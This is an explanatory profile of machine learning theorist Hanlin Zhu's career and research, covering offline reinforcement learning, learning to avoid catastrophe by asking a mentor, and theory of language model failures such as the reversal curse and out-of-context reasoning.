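# The career and research of Hanlin Zhu

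## From Tsinghua to Berkeley and OpenAI

Hanlin Zhu is a machine learning theorist who completed his PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2026. Early in his PhD he mostly studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions from the rewards that follow them. Since about 2024 he has worked mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and on why they succeed at some kinds of reasoning and fail at others. The Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab (BAIR, 2026) listed his next post as member of technical staff at OpenAI in its June showcase of graduates. Nearly all his publications are joint work, usually with three to eight authors.

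### Conversations and queries at Tsinghua

Zhu's first degree is from the Yao Class, a selective undergraduate computer science programme that Turing Award winner Andrew Yao founded at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Zhu has three papers from those years, all listing the university's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences as Zhu's affiliation.

The earliest concerns software that helps people book hotels and restaurants by conversation. At each turn, the system must choose an action, such as asking about the price range, offering an alternative or making the booking. The rule it follows is its *policy*, which developers often train by reinforcement learning, and this requires someone to define a reward. A typical scheme gives 80 points for a successful conversation and deducts 40 for a failure and one for each turn. The system then gets feedback on whether it succeeded only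 at the end, and it may rush, for instance by booking a three-star hotel for a user who wanted five stars. The scheme also requires knowing what the user wanted, but real users seldom state their goal in advance and often change it during the conversation.

*Guided Dialog Policy Learning* (Takanobu, Zhu and Huang, 2019) instead learns the reward from human conversations. It uses a form of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the reward that would explain people's behaviour. A scoring function f rates each pair of a situation s and an action a. Training alternates between adjusting f, to raise its average score on human conversations and lower it on the system's own, and improving the policy π, which receives the reward f(s, a) − log π(a|s) at every turn. Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks a in situation s, so the last term adds a little reward for unlikely choices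 and keeps the policy from settling on one way of talking. On 10,483 conversations in seven domains, the policy completed markedly more tasks than rival methods, three of which used the hand-written reward. The users in these trials were simulated, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would perform with real customers.

The other two papers are pure theory. Both start from the question of how little of a large table of numbers one must look at to learn something about the whole. In *Vector-Matrix-Vector Queries for Solving Linear Algebra, Statistics, and Graph Problems*, Rashtchian, Woodruff and Zhu (2020) considered a hidden table M with n rows and n columns. To learn about it, one picks two lists of n numbers, u and v, and receives the number uᵀMv, which is the sum of all entries of M after each is multiplied by the entry of u for its row and the entry of v for its column. If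 M records who is linked to whom in a network, and u and v use ones and zeros to mark two separate groups, then uᵀMv is the number of links between the groups.

Some properties of the whole table take few queries to test. To test for symmetry, where the entry in row i and column j always equals the one in row j and column i, one can draw u and v at random and compare uᵀMv with vᵀMu. The two numbers are always equal for a symmetric table and have a fair chance of differing for any other, so a fixed number of queries is enough however large n grows. But finding out whether a network contains a triangle takes at least on the order of n²/log n queries, nearly as many as reading every entry. The number of queries can also depend on the kind of arithmetic. A constant number is enough to establish that a table has exactly one 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere if the answers are ordinary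 numbers, but at least on the order of n are needed if each answer is only whether a sum is odd or even.

Peng Ye, also at Tsinghua, joined the three for a follow-up on the *planted clique* problem. In a network of n members, a coin flip decides whether each pair is linked. Someone may then have chosen k members at random and linked all of them to one another, and the problem is to determine whether this happened. With unlimited computing time, this is possible once k is slightly above 2 log₂ n, because chance alone almost never produces a larger fully linked group. Every known fast method needs k to be around √n. For a million members, these thresholds are about 40 and 1,000. Whether a fast method exists for values of k between them is a central open problem.

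*Average-Case Communication Complexity of Statistical Problems* (Rashtchian, Woodruff and colleagues, 2021) counts queries instead of computing time. Earlier work had shown that checking links one at a time takes about n²/k² queries. The new paper allows much stronger queries, each returning any weighted sum of the table's entries, and proves that detection still takes at least about n²/k⁴. The proof turns the problem into a game. It divides the network into roughly n²/k² groups of k members that have no pair in common, and gives each of about k²/2 players one link from every group. The players must decide whether some group is fully linked, and an information argument shows that they have to exchange on the order of n²/k² bits. They can simulate any query with about k² short messages, so a detection method with too few queries would let them decide with fewer bits than that. Most earlier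 lower bounds in this area relied on specially constructed hard cases, whereas this one holds for the random networks themselves. It still leaves a wide gap. With a million members and a planted group of 100, the number of queries needed lies somewhere between about ten thousand and a hundred million, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### Berkeley and its two advisers

Zhu moved to Berkeley's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences in autumn 2021, where Stuart Russell and Jiantao Jiao advised him. Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence with Peter Norvig. His research ranges from probabilistic reasoning and planning to the philosophical foundations of AI, and his current concerns include autonomous weapons and the long-term relationship between AI and humanity. His group also studies inverse reinforcement learning. In 2016 his student Dylan Hadfield-Menell,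 with Russell and two other advisers, described a version in which a robot learns what a person wants while the person deliberately teaches it.

Jiao's work is closer to statistics. According to Qwoted's *Jiantao Jiao*, a profile page for journalists, he received his PhD from Stanford in 2018, holds posts in Hanlin Zhu's department and the statistics department, and works on algorithms and systems for machine learning and generative AI. Banghua Zhu, another of Jiao's former students, has written with Hanlin Zhu on watermarking and on reusing stored answers to similar prompts. Michael Jordan also advised Banghua Zhu, according to UW ECE's *Banghua Zhu*.

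Zhu also appears on the *Our People* page of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley centre that studies how to keep AI systems beneficial to people. The page lists him as a graduate student from autumn 2021 but mentions no project or position, so it shows little more than that he was a student there. It still lists him as a current student, months after he graduated. The entry is useful mainly for his early interests, chiefly machine learning theory, "especially reinforcement learning theory". He also listed theoretical computer science and mechanism design (designing rules, such as those of an auction, that lead self-interested participants to a good outcome). His papers of 2022 and 2023 fit that description, and several are on learning from a fixed set of recorded experience. Later, with Russell and Ben Plaut, a postdoctoral fellow at the centre, he studied learners that avoid catastrophe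 by asking for help.

### Meta and the turn to language models

By October 2023 Zhu was affiliated with Meta AI as well as Berkeley. *End-to-end Story Plot Generator* (Zhu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) lists both affiliations, as does the May 2024 version of *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024). In February 2025, *Token Assorted* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) listed him only at Berkeley, although four of its six authors were at Meta. An internship or a visiting post at Meta would fit, but none of the three papers gives his title or dates of employment.

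The story paper describes an engineering project, which is unusual in his record. An existing method generated a plot outline point by point, using more than a hundred calls to a language model. Zhu and colleagues rebuilt that procedure with Meta's open Llama 2 model, used it to produce 12,824 plots, and trained a smaller model on them to write a whole plot at once. The time per plot fell from about 30 minutes to 30 seconds, and GPT-4 rated the quality as comparable. The team then asked people to compare 7,000 pairs of plots, trained models to predict their preferences, and used the predictions as rewards to train the plot model further with reinforcement learning. As in the 2019 dialogue paper, the reward came from human data instead of being written by hand. The final model made a modest gain, winning 60 per cent of comparisons on suspense and surprise, where 50 per cent would be a tie.

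Zhu's later theory depends on how language models learn. A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The scores depend on the model's *weights*, the adjustable numbers inside the network. A large model has billions of them. In training, the model receives a passage and a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. An algorithm called *gradient descent* then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this with the next batch of text. Most of today's language models are *transformers*, in which each token draws information from earlier ones and the model computes how much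 to take from each.

Researchers can study what a transformer could represent with ideal weights, but this leaves open whether training would reach those weights. The study of *training dynamics* addresses that question by following the weights step by step under gradient descent to see where they end up. Zhu and colleagues needed this approach for the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to answer a question that requires "B is A", because a network that can store one direction can equally store the other.

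The remaining term is *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. These steps help partly because the model reads its own output back in, which gives it more rounds of computation than a direct answer would. But writing them takes a lot of computation, and as Su and colleagues point out, many of the words only keep the prose coherent and carry little of the reasoning. Zhu's work on continuous thought, where a model keeps its intermediate steps as vectors of numbers instead of turning them into words, addresses this inefficiency.

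Zhu's collaborators changed less than his research subject. Yuandong Tian co-authored six of his papers up to December 2025, including all three with a Meta connection and those on continuous thought. Michael Jordan of Berkeley co-authored four, including the one on the reversal curse. Baihe Huang worked with Zhu on reinforcement learning theory before the two shared first authorship of the reversal curse paper, and Song Mei joined for three papers on reasoning in 2025. These counts come from dblp's bibliography *Hanlin Zhu*, which merges several people of that name and also lists papers on magnetic levitation, adrenal tumours and the price of crude oil. Affiliations and familiar co-authors distinguish his papers from theirs.

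### The dissertation and the move to OpenAI

Zhu's 2026 dissertation, *Towards Understanding and Improving Large Language Model Reasoning*, has two themes, reliability and efficiency. On reliability, it examines how models store facts during training and later combine them to reach new conclusions. It focuses on out-of-context reasoning, where the facts needed for a conclusion come from training and do not appear in the prompt. The abstract reports theory and experiments showing that models can hallucinate or fail to generalise systematically in this setting. On efficiency, the dissertation looks for more efficient ways to use computation when a model answers a question. It mainly studies continuous thought, in which one vector can hold several candidate solutions at once, and how this ability arises in training without being explicitly taught.

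The abstract omits both reinforcement learning theory, the main interest in his early student profile, and his work on asking for help. The thesis therefore covers only the later part of his doctorate. Russell and Jiao both remained his advisers to the end, and *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026), a list of that year's Berkeley theses, names them beside the title.

Little is public about Zhu's job at OpenAI. BAIR lists his title but not his team or subject, and web searches turn up no later notice that he has started. AI companies give the same title to researchers and engineers of many kinds, so it indicates almost nothing about his work. Olivia Watkins and Sam Toyer, two earlier doctoral students from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, also have this title at OpenAI. According to his entry, Toyer works on model safety, but Zhu may or may not work in the same field.

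General searches also show no interview with Zhu and no statement on AI safety that he has signed. His public appearances seem to be technical, such as a talk on continuous thought at a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. The closest he comes to a personal position is in *About me*, a copy of his homepage from his fifth year at Berkeley, where he describes himself as "broadly interested in AI safety", as well as decision-making, reinforcement learning and model identifiability. He says he is especially interested in how these subjects relate to building and evaluating AI systems that are more reliable, efficient and interpretable.

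## Reinforcement learning from fixed data and with a mentor, 2022 to 2025

Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which can hurt people when the task is dosing patients or driving a car. Much of Zhu's work in his first years at Berkeley concerns learners for which trial and error is too risky. In *offline reinforcement learning*, the learner gets a fixed set of recorded experience and no new trials. In his later work with Plaut and Russell, the learner acts in the world but can ask a mentor first.

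### Pessimism and data coverage

If a hospital's records contain 1,000 patients who took drug A, of whom 80 per cent recovered, and two who took drug C, who both recovered, a learner that picks the highest average will prescribe C. New trials would soon reveal the mistake, though some patients would get worse treatment in the meantime. An offline learner can't run new trials, so it can't correct the mistake this way. The danger grows with the number of policies it compares, because the policy with the best estimate is often one that has little data behind it and looks good by luck.

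The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which means lowering an option's estimated value more when there is less data on it. If the deduction is 1/√n for n patients, drug A scores 0.80 − 0.03 = 0.77 and drug C scores 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. This is easy when cases can be counted, but with images or continuous measurements, almost every situation occurs only once, and neural networks do not give reliable error bars. Zhu and his co-authors therefore looked for forms of pessimism that do not need error bars.

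Pessimism also reduces what the data must contain. Many earlier guarantees required data that covered every candidate policy. Let d(s, a) be the share of its time that a policy spends taking action a in situation s, and let μ(s, a) be the share of the records with that pair. If d/μ never exceeds 10, everything the policy does appears in the data at least a tenth as often as the policy does it. *Single-policy coverage* limits this ratio for only one good policy. The data need not cover the others, because a pessimistic learner will avoid them.

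### A-Crab

Zhu, Rashidinejad and Jiao (2023) built an algorithm called A-Crab on these ideas in *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning*. A-Crab has an *actor*, which is the policy being improved, and a *critic*, which is a function f(s, a) that estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and then following the actor.

For the current actor π, the algorithm chooses the critic f that minimises L(π, f) + βE(π, f). The first term, L, is the average of f(s, π) − f(s, a) over the records, or how much better the critic rates the actor's choice than the recorded action. Minimising L alone would select the critic that rates the actor lowest relative to the recorded actions. The second term, E, penalises critics that are inconsistent with the data, and β sets its weight. Few critics fit well where the data are plentiful,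 but many fit equally well where they are thin, and the algorithm then picks one with a low L. The actor then shifts towards the actions that the critic rates highly, and the two steps repeat.

The consistency term uses the *Bellman error*. A correct critic's value for the current situation should equal the reward r plus γ times the value of the next situation s′, where γ is a discount factor below 1. For a single record, the error is f(s, a) − r − γf(s′, π). ATAC, the 2022 algorithm that A-Crab modifies, penalises the square of this error. Squaring makes chance variation in rewards look like a fault in the critic, and correcting this requires an extra assumption about the functions available. In a plain average, chance variation cancels out, but real faults can too. For example, a critic that is 1 too high in one situation and 1 too low in another, equally common one has an average error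 of zero. A-Crab therefore averages the errors under many weightings of the records and penalises the largest result, so a weighting concentrated on the first situation exposes the fault.

With N records, A-Crab's shortfall against any covered policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, apart from errors due to imperfect optimisation or an imperfect set of candidate critics. A tenfold improvement takes 100 times as much data. ATAC's guaranteed limit on the shortfall shrinks as 1/N^(1/3), so the same improvement takes 1,000 times as much data, and Zhu and colleagues constructed a case in which ATAC really is that slow. They also relaxed the coverage condition by limiting a kind of average of the ratios instead of the largest one. If a policy uses some action once in 100 decisions and the data contain it once in 10,000, the largest ratio is 100, but the averaged measure is only about 1.4. The data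 always cover the policy that produced them, so with enough data A-Crab should at least roughly match that policy for a wide range of β.

The experiments test a somewhat different algorithm, in which the authors simplified the weightings to save computation and restored ATAC's squared penalty because the combination worked better. On recorded data from simulated robots, this hybrid earned more reward than ATAC in several settings, although the authors had tuned one additional parameter for each setting. Zhu was a visiting researcher at Meta at the time, according to the paper's acknowledgements.

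Two related papers reach similar guarantees by other methods. In *Optimal Conservative Offline RL with General Function Approximation via Augmented Lagrangian*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2022) estimated the ratios d/μ directly. They found that this can fail even when there is only one situation, because the estimates may describe behaviour that no policy could produce, such as action probabilities that do not add up to 1. Adding a squared penalty for such violations gives the 1/√N rate without the usual penalty for straying from the recorded behaviour, but the data must cover the optimal policy. In *Provably Efficient Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Zhu and Zhang (2023) started from an existing method for learning to reach many different goals, which worked well in practice but had no guarantee. They proved a guarantee after making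 small changes, mainly weakening a penalty that the original had left at a fixed strength. Their version learns values first and then a policy, and avoids the simultaneous minimising and maximising that makes A-Crab's critic awkward to compute.

### When the rules are simpler than the values

A-Crab's critic estimates values directly. A *model-based* learner first learns the rules of its environment, meaning what each action leads to and what reward it earns, and then plans with them. Such learners often need less data. In *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) offered one reason: the rules can be far simpler to represent than the values. They measured simplicity with circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. A function counts as simple if a circuit with a fixed number of layers can compute it and the number of gates grows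 only polynomially with the number of input bits.

Their first example amounts to a row of n light switches. Each move flips two of them, and the reward comes only when all are off. The rules are simple in the sense just given. But a move never changes whether the number of lit switches is odd or even, so the reward can be reached only if that number starts even. Computing the value function therefore requires determining whether a count is even, and a 1984 theorem shows that no simple circuit can do that. They extended the result to a broad family of problems in which the learner corrects a pattern bit by bit and the value depends on how many bits are wrong. In five simulated robot environments, small neural networks also approximated the rules more accurately than the values.

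The theorem shows only that such problems exist. Values can also be simpler than rules, as in a game with elaborate physics where every action earns the same reward. The gap is also modest, since circuits whose depth grows slowly with n can count easily. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, called the gap limited for different reasons and found a much wider one. The rules in their problems are just as simple, but computing the best policy or its value is NP-complete, and so almost certainly beyond any fast algorithm.

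### Catastrophe as a product of chances

A learner in the world will meet situations that no records cover. Pessimism gives it reason to avoid untested actions, but it still has to act, and one option is to ask for help. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), a pessimistic learner can hand a decision to a mentor. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), a learner that explores only under a mentor's guidance eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor. Both learners are Bayesian, so they keep a probability for every candidate explanation and update them all, which is rarely feasible in a complex environment. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) looked for a guarantee that does not need this calculation. The paper appeared at the International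 Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

Their model runs for T rounds. In each round, the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, and the *payoff* of an action is the chance that it avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The learner never observes payoffs, since in real life one sees only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how likely it was.

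The objective is the product of the payoffs, which is the chance of getting through all T rounds. A learner with a payoff of 0.99 in every round has a high average payoff but only about a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 500 rounds. To survive them with 99 per cent probability, it would have to keep the risk per round to about one in 50,000.

*Regret* here is the mentor's product minus the learner's. Standard theory requires only that average regret per round go to zero, which still allows a thousand serious mistakes in a million rounds. Plaut and his co-authors require total regret to go to zero as T grows, and also the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question, so that the learner becomes self-sufficient.

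### Why asking is not enough

Plaut and colleagues proved that, in general, no algorithm can meet both requirements. If the share of rounds in which the learner asks the mentor a question goes to zero, worst-case regret goes to 1. In that worst case, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe and which carries a small risk. Asking about one section gives the learner no information about the others. Suppose there are a million rounds, 1,000 questions and 25,000 sections, and the wrong action carries an average risk of one in 100,000. The learner has no information about at least 96 per cent of the sections, so it guesses wrong in about 480,000 rounds. The risks add up to 4.8, which leaves a survival chance of e^(−4.8),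 or less than 1 per cent.

The construction depends on a mentor whose behaviour can follow any pattern. Success becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is not too rich. One measure of richness is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy matching every possible assignment of two actions. The rule "operate if the reading exceeds some cutoff" has dimension 1, because no cutoff permits operating at a lower reading but not at a higher one. If the dimension is finite and no small set of situations can be disproportionately likely, both regret and the rate of questions go to zero. If an adversary may choose each situation exactly, the guarantee requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, the number of mistakes that such an adversary can force on the best possible learner. These conditions are standard for learning when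 mistakes are harmless, and they are also enough when mistakes are fatal if the learner has a mentor and a further assumption about similarity holds.

### How the learner decides to ask

The algorithm approximates the policy class with a finite set of candidate policies and keeps a weight for each. In each round it proposes an action from one candidate, usually drawn at random according to the weights. It also asks the mentor at random moments and lowers the weights of the candidates that disagree with the answer. This part of the algorithm limits how often the learner is wrong.

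As a second check before acting, the learner searches its stored answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose the action the learner now proposes. If that situation is too different from the current one, the learner asks the mentor what to do, follows the answer and stores it.

This second step limits the harm from each mistake, provided that *local generalisation* holds. This is the assumption that using the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x changes the chance of safety by at most L times the distance between the two situations, for some fixed number L. If a situation consists of n measurements, the algorithm makes on the order of T^(1/(2n+1)) mistakes, ignoring logarithms, and each reduces the chance of safety by at most on the order of T^(−2/(2n+1)). The total reduction is therefore at most on the order of T^(−1/(2n+1)), which goes to zero as T grows.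 Without this kind of assumption, a single departure from the mentor could be fatal however familiar the situation looked, and the authors show that a learner asking so rarely cannot avoid every departure.

The convergence can be extremely slow. With ten measurements, the bound on the rate of questions falls as T^(−1/42), so halving it takes about four trillion times as many rounds. A learner may do better than this upper limit in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will need few questions within a realistic time.

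### The mentor and irreversible choices

Regret measures the learner against the mentor, so the guarantee is only as good as the mentor. A mentor with a 99.9 per cent chance of staying safe in each round has about a 61 per cent chance of lasting 500 rounds, and a learner that matches this has zero regret. The authors reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to deploy the system where no such mentor exists. This is a sensible rule for deployment, but it relies on the mentor for the hardest part of safety.

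The mentor must also answer before the learner acts. A surgeon supervising a robot might manage this, but a driver with half a second to take over might not. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) concede that a mentor may not always be available and suggest learning from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, such as food poisoning. Plaut has since worked with Sarah Liaw, but not Zhu, on learners that can abstain.

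Zhu and Russell both co-authored the 2025 follow-up, which the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2026. It resolves a question left open in the first paper. The original model compares the learner and mentor in the situations the learner actually meets. Under that comparison, a rover that drives into a crater on its first day would be judged to perform well from then on, because the mentor could do no better from inside the crater. In the follow-up, the mentor makes a separate journey from the same starting point, and the learner must earn nearly as much reward as the mentor earns on that journey.

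The same kind of algorithm works without modification. Here, "payoff" describes the chances of an action leading to particular next situations. Because the learner never sees payoffs, its guarantee holds for every such payoff at once, so the learner is about as likely as the mentor to reach any given situation. If the total deviation is δ, the learner loses at most about δ in each of T steps, or Tδ altogether. As δ goes to zero, so does the average loss per step. This guarantee is weaker than the first paper's, where the total loss went to zero, but it covers reward as well as safety.

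Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It takes a lot of computation, and even with the better bound on questions, halving the rate of questions with ten measurements still takes about four million times as many rounds. They suggest that an initial set of recorded data could greatly reduce the need for questions. That would connect this work to Zhu's earlier offline papers, but neither paper attempts it.

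### Whether a learner can recognise the unfamiliar

The similarity assumption is harder to defend than the reliance on a mentor. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks, but if doctors treat 3 mm as a threshold, a small difference in size may matter a great deal. The authors answer that distance can be measured using any description of the situation in which nearby points have similar risks, not just size in millimetres. The learner needs only the distance to its nearest relevant example, not the full description or the value of L. This makes the task easier, but the distances must still come from a suitable description. The follow-up assumes that the learner computes them perfectly, and compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which does not exist.

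An experiment by Plaut and three other colleagues, not including Zhu or Russell, shows how this can go wrong. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the learner got into the habit of running right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the learner often jumped over it. The mentor was a second program trained on the test levels.

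Asking for help improved the results under every method the team tried. But when the learner asked because it was unsure which action to take, it mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall, when it had already passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better. Using a standard detector of unusual inputs on the learner's internal representation of the screen worked only about as well as asking at random.

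The team then trained a separate program on the test levels to decide when to ask. One version, which received the raw screen, asked in 11.4 per cent of moments when the coin was visible and never when it was not, and it far outperformed every other method. A second version, which received only the learner's internal representation, asked near ledges and ignored the coin. Trinh and colleagues infer that the learner had never represented the coin, since running right was enough to win in training. Two screens that differ only in the coin's position would then count as nearly identical, and a rule based on distance would not prompt a question.

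This result comes from one game, and the team did not test the algorithm from the theorems. But it suggests that a system's own internal features, the most convenient source of distances, can omit what makes a situation dangerous. Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, makes detecting unfamiliar situations one of its two core questions. He observes that researchers have studied this widely for tasks such as image classification but less for systems that act.

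## What language models fail to deduce from what they learned, 2024 to 2026

Zhu's work on the reliability of language models begins with the reversal curse, where a model that has learned, for example, that Tom is the parent of John often cannot deduce that John is the child of Tom.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as who composed a fictitious piece of music. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the model gave the right name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1 per cent. When the sentences put the name first, prompting the model with the description made the right name no more probable than a random one. Larger models did no better. A few days later, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) reported the same failure in *Physics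 of Language Models*, in models they had trained from scratch.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence, because outsiders do not know in which order its training text gave each fact. The models could easily reverse a fact stated in the prompt, so the difficulty lies in recalling learned facts in reverse.

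### Why the weights run one way

Zhu and colleagues offered an explanation in their 2024 paper for why models trained on "A → B" fail to deduce "B → A". They started with a *bilinear* model, which represents each word as a long vector of numbers. The score of B as the word after A is aᵀΘb, where a and b are the vectors for A and B, and Θ is a table of weights. Training on "A → B" adds roughly ηabᵀ to Θ, for some positive number η. This raises the score of B after A by η(a·a)(b·b), but changes the score of A after B by only η(a·b)². Long random vectors are almost perpendicular, so a·b is close to zero and the reverse score hardly changes. The two scores would always be equal if Θ had to be symmetric, but ordinary training doesn't require this.

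The second model is a one-layer transformer that reads three-token sentences, such as "Tom", "parent of", "John". The authors merged the several matrices that such a network multiplies together into one table, Y, whose entries are called the *effective weights*. For example, Y(Tom, John) is the score that "Tom" in the text gives to "John" as the next token. To predict what follows "Tom, parent of", the model uses only the scores in Tom's row.

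All the weights start at zero. Training on the sentence about Tom raises the weight Y(Tom, John) and lowers the other weights in Tom's row. The reverse question uses John's row, which no training sentence has changed. Zhu and coauthors proved that the probability of the trained answer approaches 1, while that of the reverse answer never exceeds the random-guess probability of 1/M, where M is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

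The training data also contain other pairs in both directions, which should reveal that "parent of" and "child of" are inverses. But this model's answer depends only on the first token, not the relation, so these examples could not help. The theorem therefore does not settle whether a larger network could learn the rule from them.

The experiments used a 24-layer transformer and 200 pairs of entities. The training set had 340 sentences, which gave 140 pairs in both directions and 60 in only one. Over ten runs, the model learned these sentences almost perfectly, but on the 60 missing reversals it did no better than guessing among all 800 tokens. The scores from each entity to its partner were large in every trained direction and close to zero in the untrained one. A network of this size can memorise 340 sentences without finding any rule, so the test is a little easy to fail. However, Berglund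 and colleagues saw the same failure after enlarging their dataset from 3,000 examples to 40,000.

### The missing middle step

The same argument explains why a model may need to write out its reasoning. If it learns from separate sentences that Tom is the parent of John and that John is the parent of Mary, training raises Y(Tom, John) and Y(John, Mary) but not Y(Tom, Mary). When asked for Tom's grandchild, the one-layer model gives Mary no more than the probability of a random guess. If it writes "John" first, it can use John's row to predict Mary.

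Zhu and colleagues call this property *intransitivity*. Earlier theory had explained the value of chain of thought by the limits on what a transformer can express without it. Here the table could hold a high value for Y(Tom, Mary), but training never produces one. The result applies only when the two facts appear in separate passages, since a model may learn the link directly from a passage that contains both.

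A network with more layers can look up the middle term internally. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, followed a three-layer transformer as it learned to do this. The prompt supplies the facts, so the model does not have to recall them from training. Each prompt mixes five chains of the form A → B, B → C and ends with one of the As, and the model must give the C from the same chain. The labels change every time, so memorising them does not help.

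For about the first 400 training steps, the model learned only to pick one of the five endpoints at random. Around step 800, its accuracy jumped to almost 100 per cent. The team traced both stages to the attention layers. While guessing, the model raises the score of every token that comes second in a premise and lowers the score of every token that comes first. Middle terms occur in both positions, so the two effects cancel out, leaving the endpoints with the highest scores. After the jump, the first layer attaches to each token a copy of the token that leads to it. The second layer uses these copies to find the middle term that follows from the query, and the third uses the middle term to find the endpoint.

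To test whether the lookup caused the jump, the researchers built a model that could not guess and had only three adjustable numbers, one for each step of the lookup. Its error stayed flat for about 1,000 training steps and then fell suddenly. This fits their explanation that the slow early progress comes from guessing and the jump comes from the lookup.

Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, behaved as the small model had in its guessing stage, and one distracting chain halved the probability it gave to the right answer. After further training on 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain each, it could also handle prompts with four. The authors had predicted this because the lookup works for any number of chains. The result is only indirect evidence that Llama 2 uses the same mechanism.

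Results are more mixed when the facts are in the model's weights. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models could not combine two newly taught, invented facts without writing out steps, but could when one of the facts was natural. Stronger models have since become better at combining facts they already know. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Answering immediately, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60 per cent of two-step questions and 34 per cent of three-step questions right. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a persistent gap between recalling facts and combining them. It cites evidence that a model often retrieves the intermediate answer but does not use it in its later layers.

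### One mechanism for sound and false conclusions

Models sometimes draw conclusions too readily from stored facts. Suppose the training text says that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. A model may then answer that Raul speaks French, although the text never states this. This is an example of out-of-context reasoning. If the text instead says that Alice codes in Java, the model may answer that Raul does too. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that the same mechanism produces both answers.

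They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on invented people. The training data gave one fact about everyone, such as a city, but the associated fact, such as a language, for only a fifth of them. For each of the others, the authors ranked ten possible answers by the probability the model gave them, with 0 as the top rank. For real cities and their languages, the right answer had an average rank of 0.13 or lower in every model. For arbitrary associations, such as sports with kinds of music, half of the 20 averages were below 1. A model that had learned only to name some kind of music, and picked one of the five at random, would average 2, and three of the 20 averages were no better than that. The models therefore often make false associations, but less reliably than sound ones. The authors suggest that real associations are easier to learn because they agree with what the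 models learned earlier.

Their theory again uses a one-layer transformer, but keeps the *output matrix* and *value matrix* separate, as in a real transformer, and gradient descent adjusts each of them. The 2024 analysis used a common simplification, merging the two matrices into one table before training. Both versions can represent exactly the same tables. But when Huang and colleagues trained them on 80 people, 20 of whom had both facts in the data, only the version with separate matrices could infer the missing facts about the other 60.

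The reason is that many tables fit the training data, and gradient descent leads the two versions to different ones. The merged version ends up with the table whose squared entries have the smallest sum. The version with separate matrices tends towards the smallest *nuclear norm*, a measure that is low when a few repeated patterns account for the whole table. A simplified example has one missing entry:

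| | Paris | French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | ? |

The sum of squares is smallest when the missing entry is 0, so the merged version learns nothing about Raul's language. The nuclear norm is about 2.24 if the entry is 0 but only 2 if it is 1, because the two rows are then identical. The version with separate matrices therefore fills in a 1. The arithmetic is the same with Java in place of French, because it doesn't depend on whether one fact explains the other.

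The proof also shows that this takes few examples. If training scores right answers at least 1 point above wrong ones, the inferred answers lead by at least √(p/q) or 1, whichever is smaller, where p people have both facts in the data and q have only the first. When one person in four has both facts, the lead is at least about 0.58, and it is positive even with a single example. This matches the results for large models, which needed as few as four people per association. However, the positive result assumes fixed attention and does not cover networks with several layers.

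### The Identity Bridge

This finding raised a doubt about the 2024 proof, which had relied on the merged table. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), with Zhu as third of four authors, repeated the analysis with separate matrices in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They found that the curse remains if training contains only forward facts, because the right answer to a reverse question gets the same score as other candidates.

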